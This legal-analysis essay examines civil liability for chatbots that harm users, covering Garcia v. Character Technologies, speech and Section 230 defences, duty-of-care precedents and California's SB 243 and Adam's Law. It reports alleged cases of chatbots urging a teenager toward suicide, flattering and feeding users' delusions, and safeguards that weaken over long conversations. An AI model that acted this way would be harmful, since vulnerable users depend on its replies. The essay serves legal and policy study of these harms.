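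Criminal courts have sometimes allowed punishment for words that pushed a particular person towards suicide. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend, by text and phone, to kill himself. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but kept the ban on assisting one. If civil courts followed Minnesota, it would be easier to sue over a chatbot that gave information about methods than over one that romanticised death. However, the defendants in both criminal cases acted deliberately.

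The argument that a chatbot is a service has a narrower effect. If a judge accepts it, strict product liability no longer applies, but ordinary negligence still does. The Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability defines a product as tangible property, but also includes other things, such as electricity, when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, writes in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that product law is for physical goods and never for internet services.

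### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

On 21 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) issued the first ruling on these arguments in the suits over teenagers harmed by chatbots. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The court set out her allegations, which it had to assume were true at that stage.

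Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, when its app store rating was 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one that imitated Daenerys Targaryen. He withdrew to his bedroom and left a school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would think if he could "come home right now". The character urged him to, and he took his own life moments later. Garcia complained mainly about how the company had built the app, and less about replies worsening over time, so the ruling applies to drift only by analogy.

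#### Whether the replies are speech

Judge Anne Conway first ruled that the companies could rely on the right of Character.AI's users to receive speech, although the users were not defendants. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

The companies then had to show that the replies were speech at all. They compared the app's characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected speech, and conversations on the app to those on social media. Conway asked *how* a chatbot resembles those media, and found that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

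Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media moderation. Barrett wrote that an algorithm that removes posts following its owner's instructions carries out a person's choice about what to express. She was less sure that anyone makes such a choice when the owner leaves the decision to an AI tool. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the AI tool, and said she was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech "at this stage". Her ruling left the question open, and the companies could have raised the defence again once there was evidence.

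Goldman calls Conway's doubt plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together. He thinks the real question is who is speaking. He also notes that the companies avoided this question by relying on their users' right to listen. This left them free to deny in a later defamation suit that they had published anything, but it also meant giving up some of their best arguments. Goldman seems right about the ordinary meaning of speech, but it is not easy to say who is speaking when a model writes something that nobody at the company planned or wanted.

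Garcia's position had a weakness too. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she told the court that the replies come from an unpredictable system whose workings people often cannot examine, "let alone control". That helps to show that the replies are not human expression, but it is hard to reconcile with her negligence claim, which requires that the companies could control the risk. A plaintiff who relies on drift has the same problem, but can respond by pointing to the company's choices about testing and release.

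#### Whether the app is a product

Conway accepted that courts rarely treat ideas or words as products. But an app that delivers words can be a product in other respects. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's ride-hailing app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial judge allowed product claims because the complaint did not concern any idea the app expressed. Conway therefore treated Character.AI as a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app" and not from ideas or expressions within it.

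She counted these features as design:

- the app did not confirm users' ages
- it had no way to report a problem
- the characters imitated human habits, such as stammering
- users could not exclude indecent content

The sexual messages and the remarks about suicide were content, and they may have finally harmed Sewell. Conway still let the product claims go ahead, reasoning that his harmful conversations "were only possible because of" the design defects.

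Goldman objects that app design is itself a form of expression. He also argued that a missing age check cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one online. That claim is now too broad, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sexually explicit websites.

#### Duty, Google's role and the dismissed claim

The companies said they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for a duty based on the company's control over its app. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", provided they can control that risk. This rule is close to California's general duty of care. Conway held that the companies had created a risk of this kind by releasing Character.AI to the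 public. Her reasoning is short and depends on Garcia's allegations that the companies knew of the dangers, so a judge might not follow it in a case with weaker allegations.

Google did not run Character.AI, but Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google supplied the computing power. Judge Conway let her pursue Google as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting. If other judges agree, a developer could be liable for a model that another company offers to the public. Goldman warns that developers would then stop letting others build on their models.

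Conway dismissed one claim outright, intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida, that claim usually requires offensive physical contact. It also requires that the defendant aimed the conduct at the plaintiff or that the plaintiff saw it happen, and Garcia had not known about the conversations. The claims for failure to warn, deceptive practices, unjust enrichment and breach of a child protection statute survived.

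#### The failed appeal and the settlement

The companies asked for permission to appeal immediately, which a federal judge can grant when settling a disputed point of law could end the case sooner. The free speech group FIRE supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that putting words together to convey intelligible messages "is the essence of speech", whatever technology people use. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also backed an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Judge Conway declined to consider such briefs, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

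In July 2025 Conway refused permission for an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the companies won the appeal, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations to decide it. On 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms, as Rinkerman notes. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, no jury heard the evidence, and Conway's opinion does not bind other judges.

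### Whether a weakening safeguard is a design feature or a description of words

Most of the defects on Conway's list exist before the user types anything, but a safeguard that works in the first hour of a conversation and fails in the tenth is harder to classify.

The best argument for treating the worsening as a matter of design rather than speech is that an engineer can measure it. The engineer can make the same forbidden request at the start of many conversations and again after three hundred messages, then compare how often the chatbot refuses. The difference is a property of the system, much as fading brakes are a property of a car. The company decided that the chatbot should refuse, so a court that found a defect would be holding the company to its own choice. A repair would not have to favour any opinion, since the company could test longer conversations before release or limit how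 much the chatbot remembers.

This argument also fits Barrett's reasoning, because a reply that the company tried to prevent is about as far from a human being's expressive choice as a chatbot's output can get. The company might instead invoke its users' right to receive the reply, but it had itself tried to block that reply. Even Goldman, who thinks the words are speech, is uncomfortable celebrating a right to listen when the listener was allegedly addicted and harmed himself.

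Goldman calls the line between a defect in an app and the ideas in it "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defect without discussing what the app does. Drift in a chatbot's behaviour becomes a defect only because of what the later replies mean. Nobody would sue over a chatbot whose tone drifted from formal to playful over three hundred messages. To find a defect, a jury would have to read the replies and decide that the chatbot should not have produced them, a judgment that the courts in the older cases refused to let juries make. A safeguard is also a rule about subject matter, and in *Moody* the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as protected expression. A company could therefore argue that a court order to keep a safeguard working dictates its editorial policy.

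Conway's causal reasoning doesn't resolve this. Every sentence an app displays is possible only because of the app's design. If that were enough, a lawyer could present any complaint about words as a complaint about design.

A better test may be whether the plaintiff can state the failure without asking the jury to judge the quality of a conversation. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to give information about suicide methods at any point, but the chatbot refuses less often as conversations lengthen. The jury need only decide whether the chatbot met the company's own standard, so the failure looks like one of design. If the complaint is that the chatbot became too affectionate or too agreeable, the jury has no such standard to apply, and the speech argument is much stronger. Many of the reported conversations are of this second kind.

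The Raines claim that OpenAI told ChatGPT to stay in conversations about suicide. If that is true, people at the company chose how ChatGPT would handle the subject, which makes its replies look more like the company's own expression. Proof of intention would therefore help the family establish blame but weaken its position on free speech. Drift makes blame harder to establish, but it also makes the replies look less like the company's expression. A family that pleads both theories has to be ready for OpenAI to use each against the other.

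Plaintiffs suing social media companies have recently had some success by distinguishing design from content. Meta argued before the Los Angeles County Superior Court (2025) that content, not design, had caused the injuries. In March 2026 juries nonetheless found against Meta in two cases, and one awarded $6 million, half of it punitive. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* predicts that plaintiffs will use the same strategy against OpenAI. But social media plaintiffs can complain about endless scrolling or night-time notifications without mentioning any post. Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot, which offers little except its replies.

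### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230, which Congress enacted in 1996, is a separate defence. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on the social network X, the victim can sue the user but not X. Lawfare observes that a post by Grok, the chatbot built into X, is a harder case.

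The difficulty is deciding who provided the information. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as its provider. A chatbot's reply is new text composed by the company's model, so the company seems to be at least partly its author. Christopher Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, does not think it protects ChatGPT's own content, according to Reason. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that families of victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, who are suing OpenAI, also say the company is responsible for creating and developing what its chatbot writes.

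Other lawyers think the protection extends to AI. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* relies on cases in which courts protected automated tools that treat all content alike. The model also learned from other people's writing, and the user's messages shape every reply. Reason quotes Goldman's suggestion that the law might come to see the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators".

Drift gives the co-creation argument some factual support, because a long conversation reflects months of the user's own writing. The argument is still hard to reconcile with the words "in whole or in part" in Section 230, since a company that is one of two authors is still an author. The Section 230 defence is also difficult to combine with a claim that the replies are the company's own protected expression, because it requires the company to say that somebody else provided the text. A company can avoid this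 contradiction by relying on its users' right to listen, as Character Technologies did.

So far, courts have tested the defence mainly outside chatbot cases. Conway's order in *Garcia* doesn't mention it. In October 2025, before OpenAI had answered the Raines' complaint, Bloomberg Government wrote that no defendant had yet invoked it in the chatbot suits. Vandana Joshi, who sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the Florida State shooting, tried to refute the defence in her complaint before the company could raise it.

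Meta has invoked Section 230 in lawsuits over advertisements, with mixed results. In March 2026 one judge rejected the defence in *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped word the advertisements. Another accepted it in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reported both rulings and noted that the *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost anyway because federal securities law displaced their claims. A chatbot writes its whole reply, so the reasoning in *Bouck* should apply to it with more force. Two defence lawyers have also written that judges are becoming more reluctant to apply the protection early in a case when plaintiffs allege that AI tools contributed materially to unlawful content, according to Munger, Tolles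 & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

### Later rulings and pending motions

Courts have ruled on chatbot replies in defamation suits without settling the constitutional question. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided two days before *Garcia*, OpenAI won because its disclaimers meant no reasonable reader would have taken ChatGPT's false statements as fact. The court also found no negligence, given the company's efforts to reduce errors, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). In July 2026 another judge ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported. OpenAI could cite *Walters* to show that a company can defend itself by proving it worked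 on a known fault. Its disclaimers may count for less in a case about drift, because a warning about factual mistakes does not inform a suicidal person of how ChatGPT's replies may change after weeks of conversation.

OpenAI is now making the speech and product arguments in the Florida State cases. In its first motion, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 it asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

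The point about factual information would help OpenAI less in a suicide case. A gunman could have found the same facts in a library, whereas the families in San Francisco complain mostly of encouragement that ChatGPT addressed to one person. As of early December 2026, no judge appears to have ruled on the Florida motions. No court seems to have decided, in a suit over a death or injury, whether the First Amendment or Section 230 protects what a chatbot writes.

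## The view that developers owe no duty to watch over a user's state of mind

Even if a court decides that ChatGPT is a product and that the First Amendment does not protect its replies, OpenAI can object that the families want more than ordinary care, because they expect the company to notice when a user is in trouble and step in. A carmaker has to build brakes that keep working on a long descent, but it has no duty to find out whether the driver is drunk or in despair.

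*Modisette v. Apple* (2018) is a California precedent for this view. A driver who was using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents said Apple had patented a way to lock drivers out of such apps but had not installed it. The appeals court held that Apple owed the family no duty to install it, largely because the driver's own choice to use the phone came between Apple's design and the crash. The families suing OpenAI can reply that FaceTime, unlike a chatbot, didn't write anything to the driver.

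### The rule that nobody has to protect a stranger

American negligence law treats endangering people differently from failing to help them. A strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown owes no damages, however easy the rescue would have been. The main exception is a special relationship, either with the person in danger (a jailer and a prisoner) or with the person who is dangerous (a parent and a violent child).

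The California Supreme Court explained how the exception works in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued the organisations that governed their sport. The court held that someone who sues over a failure to protect must first show a special relationship or a similar reason for the duty. A court can then use the *Rowland* factors to remove that duty, but not to create one.

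Whether OpenAI owes a duty therefore depends largely on how a judge describes the danger. If ChatGPT's replies made a user more suicidal, OpenAI helped to create the risk, and the court presumes a duty under section 1714. If the user was already suicidal and the chatbot only failed to help, the family must show that OpenAI had a special relationship with the user.

The same court described what makes a relationship special in *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018), after a student with delusions stabbed a classmate in a university laboratory. One party depends on the other for protection, and the other has some control over the means of providing it. The relationship covers a limited group of people, so the duty is not owed to the public at large. The party with the duty often benefits from the relationship too.

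Someone who talks to ChatGPT for four hours a day may well depend on it, and OpenAI controls the replies and earns money from subscriptions. But a relationship open to hundreds of millions of people hardly has boundaries, and OpenAI controls nothing in a user's life outside the conversation.

### *Tarasoff* and *Nally*

The families' best-known precedent on special relationships is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but let him go because they thought he was rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists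 must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim once they determine, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

The court held, however, that the campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff, even though they also knew of the threat, because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. By that reasoning, a chatbot company does not acquire a duty just by learning that a user is dangerous.

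*Tarasoff* also concerns violence against other people. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend it to suicide and held that a psychiatrist did not have to tell parents that their daughter might kill herself. A psychiatrist still owes a suicidal patient competent care, but that duty comes from treating the patient.

A case about a church is closer to the facts in San Francisco. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old in Los Angeles, took his own life in 1979 after counselling from his pastors. He had survived an attempt about three weeks earlier and told two of them he was sorry it had failed, but they did not pass this on. His parents sued, and an appeals court ruled that any counsellor must refer suicidal people to professionals who can prescribe medication or seek hospital care, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Will Decide Validity of 'Clergy Malpractice'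 Case*.

The Supreme Court of California reversed that decision in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). It held that "nontherapist counselors" have no duty to refer someone to a mental health professional once suicide becomes foreseeable. The term covers people other than licensed psychotherapists who counsel others about emotional and spiritual problems. The judges noted that earlier suicide cases had involved hospitals with patients in their care, and they worried that liability would discourage people from offering or seeking help.

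In a footnote in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, the majority suggested that a counsellor who claims to be competent to treat suicidal people might still owe them a duty. Justice Marcus Kaufman, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, was "baffled" by the majority's broader rule against such a duty, because he thought the evidence showed that the church had made that claim.

### Whether a chatbot is closer to the therapist or the pastor

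The comparison with a pastor favours the companies. ChatGPT has no licence and cannot prescribe anything or admit anyone to hospital, and OpenAI may not know a user's real name or location. Someone who opens it to fix a spreadsheet and later mentions their divorce has not engaged a therapist. The pastors in *Nally* had visited the young man in hospital, and one had taken him into his home. If they owed no duty to refer him, it is hard to see why a company should owe one to a user unknown to its staff.

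The families can answer that the court in *Nally* wanted to protect free counselling, whereas OpenAI runs a business. ChatGPT can also draw on months of conversation, while a pastor sees a troubled person only now and then and relies on memory. It is available in the middle of the night, when the user is most likely to be alone, and many users come to it for the private hearing and advice that a therapist provides.

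On the points that mattered most in *Tarasoff*, a general-purpose chatbot seems closer to a pastor than to a therapist. Chatbot companies lack both the professional standards therapists use to judge whether a patient is dangerous and an accepted role that includes acting on that judgment. The footnote in *Nally* could still apply to an operator that presents its chatbot as a source of treatment. Character.AI, for example, has hosted characters with names such as "Psychologist".

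*Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018) offers a compromise. Massachusetts's highest court held that a university must take reasonable steps if it actually knows that a student has recently attempted suicide or has stated a plan to do so. Staff without clinical training do not have to look for intentions the student has not expressed. A similar rule for chatbots would depend on what users write, so a company would not have to infer their mood. If his parents' account is right, Adam Raine's messages about his suicide attempts would have met that condition. A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI "knows" something that only its computers have processed.

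### What OpenAI could have known before the Florida State shooting

The question of knowledge is central to *Joshi v. OpenAI*. Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. State authorities say ChatGPT gave the gunman information about weapons and when and where to find the most people, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

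Joshi alleges that Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, had told ChatGPT he was lonely and depressed, and had repeatedly asked about suicide and school shootings. She says it advised him to see a therapist, but gave him a suicide hotline only twice and never passed the conversations to a human reviewer. In her view, the messages together were a warning, even if no single message was alarming enough.

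According to Law360's summary of its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him. The argument about knowledge has some force, because a criminology student or a frightened parent might ask many of the same questions. News From The States reported that the Florida Phoenix, a news site, had reviewed 13,000 messages that Ikner and ChatGPT exchanged over 13 months, an average of more than 30 a day. OpenAI can say that nobody could have read that much for every user. Joshi can reply that the company's software processed every message, and that negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew.

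The argument that developers owe no such duty is probably stronger in Florida than in California. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to follow California's *Tarasoff* decision, even for a psychiatrist whose patient had killed someone, because it doubted that psychiatrists could predict violence reliably. If a psychiatrist in Florida had no common-law duty to warn, a software company has a good argument that it has none either.

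Joshi's best answer is that she doesn't need a special relationship if OpenAI created the risk. Judge Conway found a duty in *Garcia* on that basis. Joshi also argues that OpenAI took on a duty to the public through its founding mission to benefit all of humanity. This argument seems weak, because a statement of purpose is not a protective service to any particular person. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, says one of the core unsettled issues is how far chatbot providers must go to identify dangerous users.

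Part of Joshi's case has little to do with drift in the chatbot's behaviour. She says ChatGPT flattered Ikner and fed his delusions, behaviour that might have worsened over time. But her complaint that it failed to piece his messages together would stand even if the chatbot behaved identically throughout, because on that account Ikner was the one who changed.

### Accounts that OpenAI had already suspended

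It is harder for OpenAI to claim ignorance when its own systems have flagged a user. In April 2026 a woman sued the company anonymously in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and encouraged him to send her death threats. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she says an automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The next day, she says, a human reviewer looked at the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting, and restored it. She also says OpenAI did nothing when she reported him.

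OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, and to give the woman's lawyers copies of the man's chat logs.

The order doesn't establish a duty to watch over users. It was temporary, and a judge can grant such an order at short notice, before deciding whether the claim is sound, if the threatened harm is serious. It also required little of OpenAI, which had already suspended the account. But the judge was willing to make the company withhold its service from a particular man after a woman had warned that he was dangerous. In the Florida case, by contrast, OpenAI says it had no way of knowing that anyone was in danger.

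The suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, go further. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at a school. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that, according to one of the suits, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months before the attack. OpenAI deactivated the account, but the shooter opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the attack.

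The victims and their families say OpenAI was negligent because it didn't tell the police. A duty to do so would require the company to act outside its own service, as the therapist in *Tarasoff* had to. In September OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company said the cases involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Those institutions also normally deal with dangerous people, so the company's argument about where to hold the trial overlaps with the argument that protection was not its job.

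### Four policy arguments and the replies to them

#### Liability may discourage monitoring

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can cite a flag because OpenAI had a system that produced one. A company worried about such suits might monitor conversations less closely. There is some evidence that duties to warn can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of violent patients had raised homicides by about 5%. Therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, or patients may have confided less, though Edwards could not observe what happened in therapists' offices.

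However, a company that doesn't monitor its users can still be liable if the law also covers what it should have known. Joshi is suing OpenAI because it allegedly flagged nothing. Companies might prefer a narrower duty like the one in *Nguyen*, which applies only to actual knowledge, but that would give them the strongest incentive not to monitor. Legislatures can reduce this incentive by specifying what companies must do to meet their duty. In California, for example, a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police about a serious threat has met the duty to protect.

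#### Reading private conversations harms users

Some users will stop writing honestly if they think a stranger might read their messages or send the police to their home, and the users with the most to hide may also have the greatest need to talk.

Critics reply that the companies already hold these conversations. OpenAI cited privacy when it resisted an order to hand over 20 million de-identified chats to newspapers suing it for copyright infringement. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. That criticism is fair, but it is a better argument for keeping fewer conversations than for inspecting them. Storing a message is also less intrusive than having an employee read it.

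A better answer is to get the user's consent. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets adults nominate a friend or relative. Rinkerman notes that OpenAI may notify that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. Users who turn the feature on have accepted the intrusion. But it does little for people who never turn it on, who may include the most isolated users.

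#### Nervous safeguards may abandon people

If fear of liability leads companies to end conversations about despair, a person with nobody else to talk to could be worse off than if the chatbot had replied imperfectly. The legal incentives also favour ending these conversations. Families can sue over a conversation that went badly, but people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to go to court. Someone it turned away would struggle to sue, because the company could say it had no duty to help.

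The plaintiffs answer that reasonable care doesn't require a company to cut people off. A chatbot can keep talking, decline to discuss methods and encourage the user to contact someone. If abrupt endings are dangerous, a careful company would avoid them too. This answers the objection in principle, but a company's lawyers may still prefer whichever response is easiest to defend. The error rate of distress-detection systems will also affect how many people companies turn away needlessly.

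#### "Drift" may be too vague for a jury

Jurors who know that a user died will read the last messages with that death in mind, and may see a steady decline where the chatbot was adapting to a sad conversation. There is no accepted unit for measuring how much its behaviour changed, and experts could disagree about whether growing warmth was a fault at all. A developer also needs to know before release how much change the law allows.

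The plaintiffs can reply that a judge would instruct the jury to decide whether the company took reasonable care, not to measure drift. Juries regularly apply that standard to surgeons and lorry drivers, although it is also vague. But surgeons have established professional practice that expert witnesses can describe. Chatbot companies have much less established practice, so the objection is stronger now than it will be once they agree on how to test long conversations.

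Holding each company to its own rules would make the standard clearer, but violations would be harder to identify if the rules were vague.

### Controlling the user and controlling the system

These arguments mostly concern a duty to control the user, which would mean judging whether someone is dangerous or suicidal and then restraining them or alerting others. A duty to control one's own system differs because it concerns what the chatbot writes. The court in *Nally* rejected a duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional, but it did not hold that a counsellor could carelessly encourage such a man to die.

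A company can do much to control its system without monitoring users, by testing long conversations before release. The privacy argument has little bearing on such tests, and a duty not to make things worse does not require a special relationship. The abandonment argument still partly applies, because a company might fix a failing safeguard by making the chatbot refuse more often. Vagueness remains just as much of a problem.

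The distinction would affect the cases differently. The Tumbler Ridge claim about the police rests almost entirely on a duty to control a user, so it could fail even if OpenAI had a clear duty to keep its safeguards working. The Raines complain mainly about what ChatGPT wrote to their son, so much of their case could survive a ruling that OpenAI had no duty to alert them. Joshi makes both kinds of claim, so a judge could dismiss one and keep the other.

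In practice the two duties overlap, because whether a reply is safe depends on who receives it. "You deserve to rest" is kind to an exhausted student but may be dangerous to someone who has just described a plan to die. To control its own output, a company therefore has to make the chatbot respond to signs of the user's state of mind. The model already processes the conversation to write its next reply, so it can use those signs without an employee reading the conversation or anyone calling the police.

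A court could require developers to take care over a chatbot's replies but not to act outside the conversation. According to the Los Angeles Times, Judge John Cole, who dissented when *Nally* was before the appeals court, thought the legislature was far better equipped to decide whether counsellors should have to do more.

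## The view that legislatures should define the duty

State legislatures have begun to define the duties of chatbot operators, as Judge Cole wanted them to do for counsellors. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. All twelve require operators to look for suicidal messages and refer the user to crisis services. Most of the laws address a chatbot's worsening behaviour only indirectly, if at all.

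### The argument for making rules in advance

With a statute, a company can know its duty before releasing a chatbot, rather than learning it from a negligence suit after somebody has been hurt. Legislators can also require a measure that engineers can build and inspectors can check, such as a reminder every three hours, so that no jury has to measure how much a chatbot's behaviour changed.

Some of the trade-offs are also political. How much of a teenager's privacy to give up for safety depends on values as much as on evidence, and voters can remove a legislator whose answer they dislike. Legislatures can act faster than courts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's first chatbot statute six months after Adam Raine's death, but the court hearing his parents' suit apparently has not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

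Some advocates of statutes want them to protect careful companies as well as users. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* calls for objective requirements on "concrete product features" and a narrow defence for operators that can show they complied in good faith.

A company could follow every specific rule while its chatbot does harm that no legislator foresaw. Lobbying also complicates the democratic case for legislation. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. Definitions can be too wide as well as too narrow. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty may easily end up running a regulated "companion".

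Legislators still need lawsuits, which often bring the problem to their attention. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, suggests that lawmakers can learn from Florida's suit against OpenAI which alleged faults they might prohibit.

### California's SB 243, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law came too late for Adam Raine's family to use, but it applies to what operators have done since that date.

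SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. A system that can do these things qualifies regardless of what its maker sells it for. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the same definition in California's later statute to cover some general-purpose chatbots. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service or office work, video game characters that cannot discuss mental health or topics outside the game, and simple voice assistants.

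SB 243 places its duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes the platform available to a user in California. A developer that only licenses its model to someone else's app has no duty under the law.

**The notice that the chatbot is not human.** The operator must give this notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

An operator may let its chatbot talk to users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a referral to a crisis line when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online.

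The referral depends on what the user writes, but the duty to prevent harmful content concerns the chatbot's own replies, which makes it the part of SB 243 most relevant to drift. If a protocol worked for fifty messages and then failed, a plaintiff would argue that it was never a protocol "for preventing" such content, while the operator would argue that the act required it to maintain a protocol and that it did so. SB 243 sets no success rate and does not require tests of long conversations. The clause also does not cover delusions, the main complaint in several of the San Francisco suits.

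If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI. It must also remind the user, at least every three hours of continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Because these duties depend on the operator knowing that the user is a minor, an operator can avoid them by not learning its users' ages.

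From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols for handling suicidal messages. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. They do not have to count harmful replies. If a chatbot's safeguards weakened so that it stopped issuing referrals late in long conversations, the operator would report fewer referrals, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

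**The suitability warning.** Operators must tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors."

Anyone who "suffers injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum matters most when many people each suffer a small injury, since a bereaved family's actual damages would be far higher. If an operator skipped the reminder for 50,000 teenagers and each could show some resulting injury, it would owe at least $50 million. The act does not define what counts as one violation, so lawyers can argue over whether ten missed reminders count as ten violations or one.

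The final clause adds these duties to whatever other law requires and relieves operators of nothing.

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a second statute, SB 1119, which the legislature named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The state Senate had approved the final version 39 to 0, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

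Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour break reminder. The deletion appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement clauses do not start until 1 July. California will apparently require no break reminder in the six months between.

Operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. From July, only a parent with a linked account can change a child's default settings. The defaults switch off push notifications and memory between conversations, and limit the child to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day.

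Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging children to harm themselves, discouraging them from taking safety concerns to an adult, claiming a special understanding of them, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, flattering them excessively or suggesting that they hide their use of it. This list is much closer to the conduct that families describe than anything in SB 243.

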